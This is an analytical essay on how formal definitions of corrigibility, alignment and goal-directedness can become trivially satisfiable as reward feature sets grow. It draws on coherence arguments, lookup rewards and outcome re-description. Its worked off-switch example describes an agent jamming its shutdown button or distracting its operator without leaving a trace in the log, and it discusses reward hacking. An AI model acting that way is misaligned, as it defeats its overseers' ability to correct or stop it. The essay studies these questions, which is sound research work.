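# Vacuous alignment criteria: how a larger feature set can make a formal definition of alignment, safety or corrigibility trivially true

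## Formal criteria, features and vacuous satisfaction

Researchers who want to prove something about an AI system's safety must first define "safe" mathematically. They write a criterion, a formal statement that a system must satisfy to count as aligned (roughly, pursuing what people want), safe, goal-directed or corrigible. A corrigible system is not motivated to prevent, cause or manipulate its own correction or shutdown. A criterion is useful only if some systems fail it. It is vacuous if every possible behaviour satisfies it, and some well-known candidates are vacuous when the system's goal is allowed to depend on enough detail.

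The best-known case comes from decision theory. Coherence arguments hold that an agent whose choices do not maximise expected utility is following a strategy that some other strategy beats, so a very capable agent should look like a utility maximiser. A utility function assigns a number to each whole outcome. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because one can always write down a function that assigns its highest number to the agent doing exactly what it does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that the arguments rule out no behaviour. An engineer therefore cannot predict what an agent will do from the claim that it maximises expected utility, unless the claim also specifies what the utility function may depend on.

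### The off-switch example

A small example is enough to define the terms. An agent has a job to finish and an off button that can stop it. It chooses one of four actions, once. Leave means that the agent leaves the button alone, and the operator presses it with probability 0.5. Disable jams the button so that nobody can press it. Press means that the agent presses the button itself. Distract means that the agent keeps the operator busy, which lowers the probability of a press to 0.05. If the button is pressed, the episode ends in Off. Otherwise, the agent finishes the job and the episode ends in Done. A log records Disable and Press but not Distract.

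| Action | Chance of Off | Chance of Done | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Disable | 0 | 1 | "disable" |
| Press | 1 | 0 | "press" |
| Distract | 0.05 | 0.95 | none |

The example builds on earlier models of shutdown. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) modelled shutdown in three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press a button or don't, and the agent acts again. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later described a state in which the agent can leave a button alone, lower the chance of a press or raise it, and Thorstad (2026) restates that version in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The example adds Distract and the incomplete log to represent a concern that Soares and colleagues raised about penalties. If programmers penalise deception, an agent that still gains from misleading them has a reason to look for unusual methods that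 their definition of deception doesn't cover.

This example is a Markov decision process, a term from reinforcement learning, where agents learn from a numerical reward. A state is a description of the world at one moment, and the three states here are the start, Done and Off. An action is what the agent does in a state, and the table gives the probability that each action leads to each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The example has four policies that never randomise and infinitely many that do. A history is the full sequence of observations and actions up to a given moment, such as "start, Distract, Done".

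A reward function assigns a number to states, actions or histories. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy's value in the standard way, as the average total reward over all chance outcomes, usually with later rewards given less weight. With a single step, the value is the expected reward of that step. Suppose that Done has reward 1 and Off has reward 0. Leave then has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, while Distract has 0.95, Disable 1 and Press 0. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward, and uniquely optimal if every other policy has a lower one. Disable is uniquely optimal under this reward function. A policy that randomises among the four actions cannot be uniquely optimal under any reward function, because its expected reward is a weighted average of theirs.

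A feature set consists of the facts about a state or history on which a reward function may depend. The example has six possible histories, since Leave and Distract can each end in two ways, while Disable and Press can each end in only one. If the feature set contains only the final state, a reward function can give those six histories at most two different numbers. Adding the log entry raises the maximum to four. If the feature set contains the whole history, the reward function can give each of the six a different number.

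A commenter on *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, a forum post by Alex Turner (TurnTrout), suggested writing the utility of a policy π as r(f(π)), where f extracts the policy's features and r scores them. People tend to argue about r, but the choice of f can already determine the conclusion, and authors sometimes make that choice within an axiom that looks innocuous. For example, Thornley assumes that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to the shutdown button, which removes that action from the feature set. With five further assumptions, he proves that an agent that prefers carrying on to shutting down will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. Thorstad disputes the axiom, not the proof, arguing that once the history also includes a human request to shut down, an agent that cares about human preferences has good reason to distinguish obeying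 the request from dodging it.

### Why a larger class makes a criterion easier to meet

A criterion is a statement with quantifiers, such as "there is" and "for every". A typical criterion is that there is a reward function in class C for which this policy is optimal. The feature set usually determines C. Nearly any class contains a constant reward function, which makes every policy optimal, so every policy satisfies this criterion. Requiring the policy to be uniquely optimal rules out constant reward functions, but the criterion still weakens as C grows.

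Adding a feature can shrink the set of policies that the criterion excludes, but it can never enlarge it. If a policy meets the criterion for a class C of reward functions, then some reward function R in C makes that policy uniquely optimal. Adding a feature enlarges C to C′, which still contains R because a reward function can ignore the new feature. The policy therefore still passes. A policy that failed before may now pass, because one of the new reward functions may make it uniquely optimal.

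*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains a simple example. An agent spends half its time in each of two states and can do A or B in each. The goal is for it to do different things in the two states, so the policies AB and BA should be equally good, and both better than AA and BB. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, a policy's value is a sum of one term for each state. The values of AB and BA then add up to the same total as the values of AA and BB, since both pairs contain the same four terms. AB and BA therefore cannot both be better than AA and BB, so no reward function in this class gives the desired ordering. A reward machine, which is a reward rule with a small memory of earlier events, can give it. The agent, the environment and the goal are unchanged, and the goal becomes expressible because the class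 of reward rules is larger.

The failure is fairly general. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of paths through the environment. For each kind, they found tasks that no reward function can capture if it depends only on the current step.

Give the reward the whole history and much of this resistance disappears. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, examined the claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of histories. If the ordering obeys the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern (it is complete, transitive, continuous and unaffected by mixing in a common alternative), then a classical theorem supplies a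 utility function u over histories. It remains to cut u into rewards. Let the reward for a new step t after history h be

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

Summed over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one. So the reward hypothesis holds, and Bowling and colleagues themselves say that it holds trivially. For a reward that depends on the latest step alone they need a fifth axiom, which is equivalent to requiring that

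u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

with γ(t) between 0 and 1. In words, an early event may add a fixed amount to the worth of what comes later and may scale it down, but may not reverse its order. A goal such as "finish the job if the operator said yes, and stop if the operator said no" breaks this rule when the answer appears only in the first step. The restricted hypothesis therefore excludes some goals that people actually have. It has content, and the content came from the restriction.

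Criteria that begin with "for every", by contrast, become harder to meet as their class grows. Impossibility results need extra care because they often involve two classes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a theorem that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the requirements that Soares and colleagues set for shutdown if the agent simply maximises the discounted sum of that reward. The theorem covers environments where the agent can switch itself off, overwrite its own reward signal, and enter states that humans consider catastrophic but where the reward is positive. Such a theorem would be harder to prove for a larger class of reward functions but easier for a larger class of environments, since one reward function would then have to meet the requirements in more of them. The paper's remedy is outside the class of single reward functions, as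 it uses several separate rewards in strict order of priority.

### Three defects

The most obvious defect in a formal criterion is vacuity, which means that every policy satisfies it. We then learn nothing about a system from its passing. To test for vacuity, we can look for a policy that fails and, if we find none, try to prove that none exists. The obvious repair is to use a narrower feature set, but the narrowing needs an independent justification.

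A criterion can also be so strict that only useless agents meet it. In the off-switch example, only Press satisfies "the episode is certain to end in Off", and an agent that always presses never finishes a job. The same problem is harder to see in a definition by Skalse and colleagues, who study proxies, meaning reward functions that a system optimises in place of the one people care about. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward lowers the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all policies including randomising ones, only two kinds of proxy qualify when the true reward is not constant. One is a constant, which gives the agent no reason to prefer any policy. The other ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, and anyone who could write it would not need a proxy. If the policy set is finite, for instance because policies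 may not randomise, other unhackable pairs always exist (leaving aside sets where all policies behave alike), so here too the strictness depends on a class, in this case the class of policies.

TurnTrout reports a similar result for a small decision process, where a reward on states can leave the agent open to correction towards every policy only if the reward is constant, and the agent is then open only in a weak sense.

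Some criteria contain an "if", such as "if somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down". An agent that chooses Disable satisfies this criterion because nobody ever presses its button, and it would do so even if its builder had left out the shutdown code. Logicians call such a sentence vacuously true, but the criterion need not be vacuous in the sense used above, because an agent that leaves its button working and ignores a press fails it. The same problem arises if the criterion is a conditional probability, such as the probability of shutdown given a press. That probability is undefined for Disable, so whoever writes the criterion has to decide whether undefined means pass or fail. Soares and colleagues avoid the problem by pairing their "if pressed" requirement with a separate one against giving the agent a motive to prevent the press.

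A criterion can have none of these defects and still permit behaviour that its author would dislike. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a definition of not resisting shutdown that allows an agent to resist for a while, and even influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. The paper acknowledges this. The definition has some value because it excludes agents that never shut down, but it excludes little else.

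### Two questions

An explanation of what a criterion excludes should name policies. In the off-switch example, this means stating, for each of the four actions, whether an agent that takes it passes. An author who wants to admit Leave and exclude Disable, Press and Distract can then quickly check whether the formal statement does so.

Leave and Distract produce the same blank log, and each can end in Done or in Off, so nobody can tell from the log and the ending of one episode which of them the agent chose. A criterion can treat them differently because of what the agent did only if somebody provides that fact, whether by building a better log, defining distraction, or asking the operator. This need is easy to overlook when the mathematics works. In the discussion under TurnTrout's post, one participant presented a utility function over histories of actions and observations that mostly makes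 the agent in the post's example corrigible, and then called the solution hacky. The function works because someone who already knew which action was bad wrote that into it.

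## First check: can every behaviour meet the criterion?

That hacky utility function is a relative of a construction that works for any behaviour at all. Take a policy π that never randomises, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

This is called the lookup reward for π because computing it means looking up what π would do and comparing that with the action taken. It should be the first test of any proposed criterion of the form "there is a reward function for which this policy is optimal". If the permitted class of reward functions contains a lookup reward for every policy, every policy meets the criterion.

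To prove this, suppose that every episode lasts n steps. The policy π is optimal because it gets a reward of 1 at each step, for a total of n, and no step gives more than 1. Now consider a policy that has a positive chance of reaching some history and then taking an action that π would not take there. When it does so, it gets 0 at that step and can't make up the loss, so its expected total is below n. π is therefore the only optimal policy, provided we treat two policies as the same when they differ only in histories that neither ever reaches, since such policies behave identically.

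If episodes can end early, the definition needs a correction. Suppose π shuts the agent down at the first step and so gets a total reward of 1. A policy that refuses to shut down gets 0 at that step, but if it then does what π would have done for nine more steps, it ends up with 9. The simplest correction is to give a reward of 0 for the action π takes and −1 for any other, so that a longer episode brings no advantage. Checks of shutdown criteria should use the corrected version, because shutdown ends episodes early.

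Skalse and colleagues use these repaired numbers to prove that any policy in any Markov decision process is optimal for some reward function. Their policies depend only on the current state, and their reward functions depend only on the current state and action. Let R(s, a) = 0 if π has a positive chance of taking action a in state s, and −1 otherwise. Then π always gets a reward of 0, and no reward is positive, so π is optimal. If π never randomises, it is also the only optimal policy, with the same proviso about states that it never reaches. If it does randomise, it ties with every policy that takes only actions π sometimes takes in the same state. If π takes every action with some probability in every state, the reward is 0 everywhere and all policies tie.

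If the reward may depend on the action and on everything the policy depends on, then every policy has a lookup reward. Forbidding the reward to depend on the past therefore doesn't exclude lookup rewards for agents that ignore the past themselves, as the proof by Skalse and colleagues shows.

### Counting the behaviours that pass

Suppose an agent acts three times, each time receiving one of two observations and then choosing one of two actions. There are 2 possible observation sequences at the first step, 4 at the second and 8 at the third, which makes 14 decision points. A deterministic policy picks one of two actions at each, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 deterministic policies.

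This count leaves out the agent's own earlier actions because, under a deterministic policy, the observations determine them. Including them would give 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 decision points and more than four trillion policies, but nearly all of these would be duplicates that differ only in situations they never reach.

If every sequence of observations can occur, each of the 16,384 policies is uniquely optimal for its own lookup reward. The criterion "some reward function on histories makes this policy uniquely optimal" therefore excludes none of them. The margin can be small, but any positive margin is enough. For example, if the observations are fair coin flips, a policy that departs from π at just one of the eight final decision points earns an average reward of 2.875 instead of 3. With a fourth step, there are 30 decision points and over a billion policies, and the criterion still excludes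 none.

Narrower feature sets change the count a great deal. Keep the observations as coin flips that the agent cannot influence, and ask how many of the policies can be uniquely optimal:

| The reward may depend on | Policies that can be uniquely optimal |
|---|---|
| current observation and action | 4 |
| current observation, action and step number | 64 |
| the whole history | 16,384 |

The drop occurs because some policies react to earlier observations that don't affect the reward. Such a policy takes different actions in two situations, even though each action would earn the same reward in both. If one action earns a higher reward than the other, the policy takes the worse action in one of the situations. If the rewards are equal, other policies tie with it, so in neither case is it uniquely optimal. With the step number included, only the 6 combinations of step and observation matter,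 which gives 2⁶ = 64 policies. Without it, there are 2 combinations and 4 policies.

On the narrowest feature set, the criterion excludes 16,380 of the 16,384 policies, so it is not vacuous. It may still exclude the wrong ones, because it rules out every agent that receives an instruction in the first observation and follows it for the rest of the episode.

### The corner test

Counting by hand soon becomes impractical, but the geometry of expected reward supplies a general test. Let v range over the possible feature values, such as "the episode ended in Off". In a one-step problem, a policy π produces each value with some probability p(v), and its expected reward is

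r(v₁) p(v₁) + r(v₂) p(v₂) + …

with one term for each value. In longer problems the same formula holds if p(v) is the expected number of times that v occurs, with later occurrences given less weight if the problem discounts later rewards. Skalse and colleagues call these numbers visit counts.

Each policy therefore corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the numbers p(v). An agent can also pick one of several policies at random at the start and stick to it, which produces all the points between those policies' points. In a finite problem, all these points together form a solid shape with flat faces and corners (or a flat figure or line segment, if there are few features). Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and its optimal policies are those whose points lie farthest in that direction.

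By the corner test, a policy can be uniquely optimal for some reward function on a given feature set exactly when its point is a corner of the shape and no other policy has the same point.

The condition is necessary because a point that is not a corner lies midway between two other points of the shape. Its expected reward is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well or better. A policy that shares its point with another ties with it under every reward function. The condition is also sufficient, because for any corner of such a shape, some flat surface touches the shape only there. The coefficients in that surface's equation, with the right sign, are a reward function that makes the corner's policy uniquely optimal. When the reward may depend on state and action, a lookup reward is one such set of coefficients.

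To apply the test to the off-switch example, suppose first that the end state is the only feature. Each action is then described by its chance of ending in Off, which is 0 for Disable, 0.05 for Distract, 0.5 for Leave and 1 for Press. The shape is the line segment from 0 to 1, and its only corners are the two ends, so only Disable and Press can be uniquely optimal, whatever values we assign to Off and Done. Leave, for instance, has the same chances as a coin toss between Disable and Press, so it is optimal only if Off and Done have the same value, in which case every action is optimal.

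With the log added, the four feature values are Off with a blank log, Done with a blank log, Done with "disable" and Off with "press". The four actions become the corners of a tetrahedron, so each can be uniquely optimal.

| Action | Can be uniquely optimal on end state alone | Can be uniquely optimal on end state and log | A reward on end state and log that does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | no | yes | 1 for Off with a blank log, otherwise 0 |
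| Disable | yes | yes | 1 for Done with "disable", otherwise 0 |
| Press | yes | yes | 1 for Off with "press", otherwise 0 |
| Distract | no | yes | 1 for Done with a blank log, otherwise 0 |

The log separates Leave from Distract, even though a single episode isn't enough to tell them apart. Expected reward is an average over episodes, and Leave ends in Off ten times as often as Distract does. A reward for "Off with a blank log" has an expected value of 0.5 for an agent that leaves the button alone and 0.05 for one that distracts the operator.

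This depends on the numbers in the environment. If distraction had no effect on the operator, Distract and Leave would share a point, neither could be uniquely optimal, and the count would fall back to 2 of 4. If we instead add a fifth action, Delay, which also leaves a blank log and gives a 0.3 chance of Off, its point lies between those of Leave and Distract (choosing Leave with probability 5/9 and Distract with 4/9 has the same effect), so the test excludes it and 4 of the 5 actions pass. A toy example with few actions can make a criterion look emptier than it is, because there may be no action whose point lies between others and so none to exclude. An author should therefore run the check in the environments where the criterion is meant to apply.

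A policy that randomises never passes a uniqueness criterion, so it makes sense to call such a criterion vacuous if every deterministic policy passes it.

Whether a criterion is vacuous also depends on its wording. Requiring a reward function that makes one policy best is much less demanding than requiring one that ranks all the policies in a given order. Skalse and colleagues studied a process with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. A reward function on states and actions can make any of the four best, but it can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings without ties. So with the same feature set, "some reward makes this policy best" is vacuous, while "some reward produces this ranking" excludes half of the candidates.

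The author first lists the policies that the environment allows, including at least one that the author is sure should fail. If the permitted reward functions include that policy's lookup reward, the policy passes, which is a problem for the criterion. If they don't, the author can compute the policy's point and check whether it is a corner.

### The dispute over coherence arguments

The lookup reward is best known from a long argument about what follows if an AI system is rational. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) opens with the question of why expected utility should be the right way to make decisions, and why an AI would care about a formalism popular with academics. His answer is the coherence argument from the previous section, that an agent whose choices fit no utility function defeats itself, and a very capable agent should not do that. Suppose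 an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap to something it prefers. A trader can offer it three swaps that return its original fruit and leave it three cents poorer. Decision theorists call the agent's strategy dominated, because another available strategy (here, refusing to trade) is better by the agent's own standards.

Many people took this further. Shah has described an argument he used to hear, that a superintelligent system will be rational, so it will maximise expected utility, so it will gather resources, protect itself and kill us all. He objected in 2018 that saying a system maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour if the utility function may depend on the entire history of the universe. A robot that just twitches perfectly maximises its own lookup utility, but it doesn't gather resources or protect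 itself. We can no longer be sure that the fruit trader is irrational either, since it might like going round in circles. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. They end up where they started with less money, but they got the trip they wanted.

As mathematics, this is the construction at the start of the section, and it is correct. What people dispute is how much it matters.

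Grace accepts the construction but replies that an argument can be informative without ruling out any behaviour, because it may make some behaviours more likely than others. Grace also argues that fitting a utility function to a robot's movements from outside does not make the robot coherent. Coherence is a relation between behaviour and the preferences and beliefs the system actually has. If those conflict, and the system or its builder can notice and repair the conflict, its behaviour will change, even though the old behaviour also maximised some utility function.

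She imagines an assistant program that offers to buy its user a gym membership at $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6, which is $1 more than the original price, and can't go to the morning classes. Some utility function over histories ranks this sequence of purchases first. But if the program actually favours having a membership, having a better one and having more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, then it is giving away money for nothing by its own standards and has a reason to change.

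Besides expected-utility maximisation, the appeal to probability has to assume that some utility functions are more likely than others. Suppose we know only that the agent with 14 decision points maximises one of the 16,384 lookup rewards, all equally likely. We watch one episode, which reveals its choice at 3 decision points and leaves 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible policies. At any decision point we haven't seen, half of these policies choose one action and half choose the other, so our forecast is still fifty-fifty.

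Grace does believe this. She argues that AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, and that removing their inconsistencies should leave them with a tidier version of the same concerns. An agent that is vague about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will more likely settle on twelve than come to value one exact sequence of purchases. This is plausible, but it is a hypothesis about how people build AI systems and how those systems change. Grace is also careful not to overstate it, noting that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

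Her other reply has a different problem, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised in a comment on Grace's essay. If coherence depends on internal preferences, someone has to explain what an internal preference is. Grace's tentative answer, in a footnote, involves a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again a description of behaviour. Ngo compared utility to a video game character's health points. Within the game, one can prove that more health points are better, and they clearly have something to do with health. But a doctor who tried to build the artificial liver with the most health points would be making a mistake, because health points aren't defined at the level of cells and tissues.

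I think Ngo is right about the gap, though it doesn't refute Grace.

She illustrates the difference with two couples in parked cars. One couple is happily chatting, and the other is deadlocked over whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically, yet we'd expect the second to move off once the argument is over. Internal facts like these can matter before anyone has a good definition of them. But an author who writes "preferences" into a formal criterion has to define them without falling back on behaviour, or the lookup reward will make the criterion trivial again.

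In the same discussion, Shah and Grace disagreed less than their titles suggest. Grace distinguished a system that weakly has goals, meaning that it has some drive toward something at least some of the time, from one that pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Pressure toward coherence might turn the first kind into the second. Shah agreed that this argument makes sense, though neither of them knew how strong the pressure is. He doubted the earlier step, from "intelligent" to "has goals at all", which he thinks no theorem establishes. For example, he found it questionable at best whether the language model GPT-3 cares about anything. Grace then summarized the debate for AI Impacts, and Shah told her that the summary looked good.

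The lookup utility also fails to predict behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* likens it to explaining events by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. The comment proposes calling a system goal-directed only when treating it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it, an idea that belongs with the measures of goal-directedness discussed later. Shah worried that this would count too many systems as goal-directed, since many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal.

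### Utility over final states

Defenders of coherence arguments can give a better reply by specifying what the utility function may depend on. The fruit example works because we assume that the agent cares about the fruit and money it ends up with, not about how it got there. Under that assumption, some policies are impossible to rationalise.

Suppose a world has two states, A and B. The agent starts in either with equal probability and makes one move, to whichever state it chooses. It has four deterministic policies: always go to A, always go to B, stay put, or swap. Utility depends only on the final state. If one state is worth more than the other, the only optimal policy is to always go to that state. Staying put and swapping are optimal only when A and B are worth the same, and then every policy is optimal. The corner test gives the same result, because an agent that stays or swaps ends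 in A half the time, midway between the two corners.

The reasoning extends to many states and steps, as long as the world is deterministic and the agent always knows which state it is in. Suppose that at some moment a policy moves to A from one state where B was also available, and would move to B from another state where A was also available. If the policy is optimal, A and B must be equally good, so the final states they lead to must have equal utility. Each such inconsistency adds an equation. If the equations link all the final states, the utility function must be constant, and the policy fails the criterion "optimal for some non-constant utility over final states". A policy passes if its inconsistencies leave at least two groups of final states unlinked, because we can rank the groups by its choices between them.

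So coherence excludes some behaviour when utility depends only on final states. This doesn't contradict Shah, whose objection concerned utility over whole histories. The exclusion also disappears if we allow rewards along the way, because we can reward whatever the policy does at each step by enough to outweigh anything that happens later.

Restricting utility functions to final states rules out less than it seems to. If the final state contains a complete record of what the agent did, a utility function over final states can depend on that record and so work like a lookup reward. The log in the off-switch example is a partial record, and adding it raised the count from 2 to 4. Real final states contain many such traces, in computer memory and elsewhere. The reply therefore works only if final states are described coarsely enough to leave these traces out, and no coherence argument determines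 how coarse the description should be.

### What the theorems prove

The step from "avoids dominated strategies" to "maximises expected utility" also has a problem. People usually justify it with the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, by which an agent's preferences fit some utility function exactly when they obey the four axioms listed in the previous section. The theorem is not about dominated strategies, so the step also needs a separate argument that an agent who breaks an axiom will suffer avoidable losses. Such arguments have premises that one can reject.

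The weak point is completeness, the axiom that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent might have no preference between two very different options, A and B, and still have none between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. If it were indifferent between A and B, it would prefer B to A−, so its preferences are incomplete. An agent that starts with A has no objection to swapping it for B, or to then swapping B for A−. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with something worse than it had.

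The agent can avoid making both trades, though, by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, it then refuses to trade B for A−. If its strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead, this rule protects it from all such traps and never requires it to act against a preference. It then loses nothing it cares about, even though no utility function represents its preferences. It is still disputed whether such an agent would eventually find it worthwhile to fill the gaps in its preferences.

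This agent's behaviour maximises a lookup reward, as all behaviour does, but its preferences cannot be represented by a utility function. The claim that capable agents maximise expected utility is therefore trivially true of their behaviour if the utility function may depend on whole histories. The claim is not trivial when it is about preferences, but the theorem does not establish it for agents that merely avoid dominated strategies.

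Yudkowsky's observation that circular preferences lead to losses still holds for agents that care about what they end up with, and training that grades a system on its results is a reason to expect such agents. Shah's objection applies to any argument that doesn't assume agents care about what they end up with. To make coherence a criterion that some policy could fail, an author must first state which outcomes count as different. Decision theorists call this the problem of re-describing outcomes.

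## Deciding which differences between outcomes may count

The philosopher John Broome gives a well-known example of re-description in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice is planning a holiday. He prefers staying home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because turning down the mountains to stay home would be cowardly. Each preference makes sense, but together they form a cycle, which the transitivity axiom forbids.

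The usual defence of the axiom is that we described Maurice's options badly. He likes staying at home when the alternative is Rome, but dislikes it when the alternative is mountaineering. If we count these as two outcomes, his ranking from best to worst is home (having turned down Rome), Rome, mountaineering, home (having turned down mountaineering), which is no longer circular.

Unfortunately, splitting outcomes can also make senseless preferences transitive. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines Herb, an investor who only wants a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. His preferences become transitive if buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer and buying Fiat when it isn't are counted as different outcomes.

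In fact it works for everyone. Once we describe each outcome as "x, having turned down y", a lookup reward fits any pattern of choice, because each re-described outcome turns up in only one choice and no two choices can conflict. For an agent who chooses between every pair of options, the numbers are:

| Options | Possible patterns of choice | Transitive as first described | Transitive after re-description |
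|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 64 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 1,024 |

In 1975 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that if nothing constrains how we interpret consequences, we can always interpret them so that the axioms hold, and the theory is then empty both as a description of choice and as advice. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells a 1993 example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which politeness produces the cycle. A guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple over the big one because the host gets whatever is left. Someone who sees only the fruit will think that the guest is inconsistent. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do.

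Re-description also deals with the Allais paradox, a famous violation of the axiom about mixing in a common alternative. Collins, in *Anomalies in expected utility theory*, gives a version that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Tversky used. Bet A pays $2,500 with probability 0.33, $2,400 with probability 0.66 and nothing with probability 0.01. Bet B pays $2,400 for certain, and 82% of participants chose it. Now take a 0.66 chance of $2,400 away from both bets. Bet C pays $2,500 with probability 0.33, Bet D pays $2,400 with probability 0.34, and most people choose C. No utility function over money allows both choices, because B over A requires

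0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.01 u(0)

and C over D requires the reverse.

But perhaps winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is worse than just winning nothing. Suppose that money is worth its face value and that this worse outcome is worth −$1,000. Bet A is then worth 825 + 1,584 − 10 = $2,399, just less than B's $2,400, and C is still worth more than D, at $825 to $816. *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* explores the idea that expected utility theory seems to fail because money alone doesn't describe the outcomes, and that people will give up some money to avoid regret.

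People do feel regret, so this is a reasonable explanation for choosing B and C. But a $20 penalty on winning nothing in Bet C would explain choosing A and D equally well. Utility over money allows only two of the four possible pairs of choices (A with C, and B with D), while utility over re-described outcomes allows all four. In a London School of Economics thesis, Faria da Costa argues against re-description as a general solution to cases like this.

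### Broome's principle

Broome responds by restricting which differences count. On his principle, we should treat two outcomes as distinct exactly when some difference between them would make a preference for one over the other rational. He calls such a difference a justifier. If staying at home really is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, the cowardice makes it worse, so Maurice can count staying at home as two outcomes and keep his transitive ranking. But having Volkswagen on offer doesn't change the return on a Fiat share, so Herb has only one outcome called "Fiat", and his preferences are circular.

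Broome also states the rule as a requirement of indifference. We may split outcomes as finely as we like, but we must be indifferent between any two that don't differ in a justifier. The two versions have the same effect, just as giving all values of a feature the same reward has the same effect as deleting the feature from the reward function. Thornley's indifference condition for the shutdown button is a requirement of this kind.

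The principle adds a judgement about what is worth caring about to a theory that was supposed to be purely formal. Broome thinks this is unavoidable, and in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) he uses it to argue that a moderate version of David Hume's view is untenable. Humeans believe that no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of your finger. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. But if every difference between outcomes may count, the axioms exclude no combination of choices. If some differences may not count, a preference based on one of them is irrational on its own, which no Humean can accept.

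The obvious objection is that we need to know what the justifiers are. In Filipović's version of Maurice's story, Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Feeling silly is a justifier if it makes staying at home worse, but that's hard to settle without first deciding whether Maurice is right to treat the two outcomes as different. If silliness counts, we must also explain why Herb's hatred doesn't. If silliness doesn't count, Maurice may ask why he should follow a rule that requires him to ignore something he cares about.

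This shows that the principle is hard to apply in general, not that it is wrong. Someone writing a formal criterion has an easier job than Broome, because they only need to list the differences that count in one application and defend that list.

Re-description also weakens the usual argument for transitivity. Suppose Maurice has a mountaineering trip booked. He pays a little to swap it for Rome, then a little more to stay at home instead. The trader now offers him mountaineering again. This makes staying at home cowardly, so he pays a third time and is back where he started, even though his re-described preferences were transitive throughout. Broome thinks the trader is cheating, like someone who steals Maurice's shirt and sells it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader knows nothing that Maurice doesn't, and that an argument from exploitation has no practical point unless transitivity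 protects people from this sort of trade. The same problem arises in the dispute about coherent AI systems.

Filipović would rather describe outcomes coarsely, as things that people can choose and exchange regardless of the other options available. On this view, $100 stolen can still differ from $100 received as a gift, because that difference doesn't depend on the alternatives. The drawback is that Maurice's preferences are then both reasonable and intransitive, so transitivity can't be a universal requirement of rationality.

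### Letting the agent decide

Other philosophers have tried to avoid triviality without telling anyone what to care about. In 1996, James Dreier proposed asking the agent for more preferences. Maurice's re-described ranking implies that he would rather stay home after turning down Rome than go mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if mountaineering is available, staying home means turning down mountaineering, not Rome. But he can imagine it by asking whether he would rather stay home than climb if staying weren't cowardly. If he wouldn't, his preferences are inconsistent even after re-description, so an agent can fail Dreier's test.

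Mamou objects that reasonable people can fail the test. Mauricette has the same cyclic preferences as Maurice, but for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and she prefers Rome to the mountains. But Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. She would rather ski than stay at home whatever she turned down, so she fails the test that Maurice passes. She would pass if we split Rome instead of home, but then either Dreier needs a rule for which outcome to split, or the agent has to check every imaginary comparison. With three options, there are 6 re-described outcomes and 15 pairs of them, and the agent could only ever choose between the outcomes in 3 of those pairs.

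Filipović raises a worse problem for Dreier's test, which is that Herb can also have the imaginary preferences it requires. He might well prefer getting a Fiat after turning down a Renault to getting a Volkswagen. Any set of choices fits some consistent set of imaginary preferences, so if we can observe only behaviour, Dreier's test can't rule out any set of choices.

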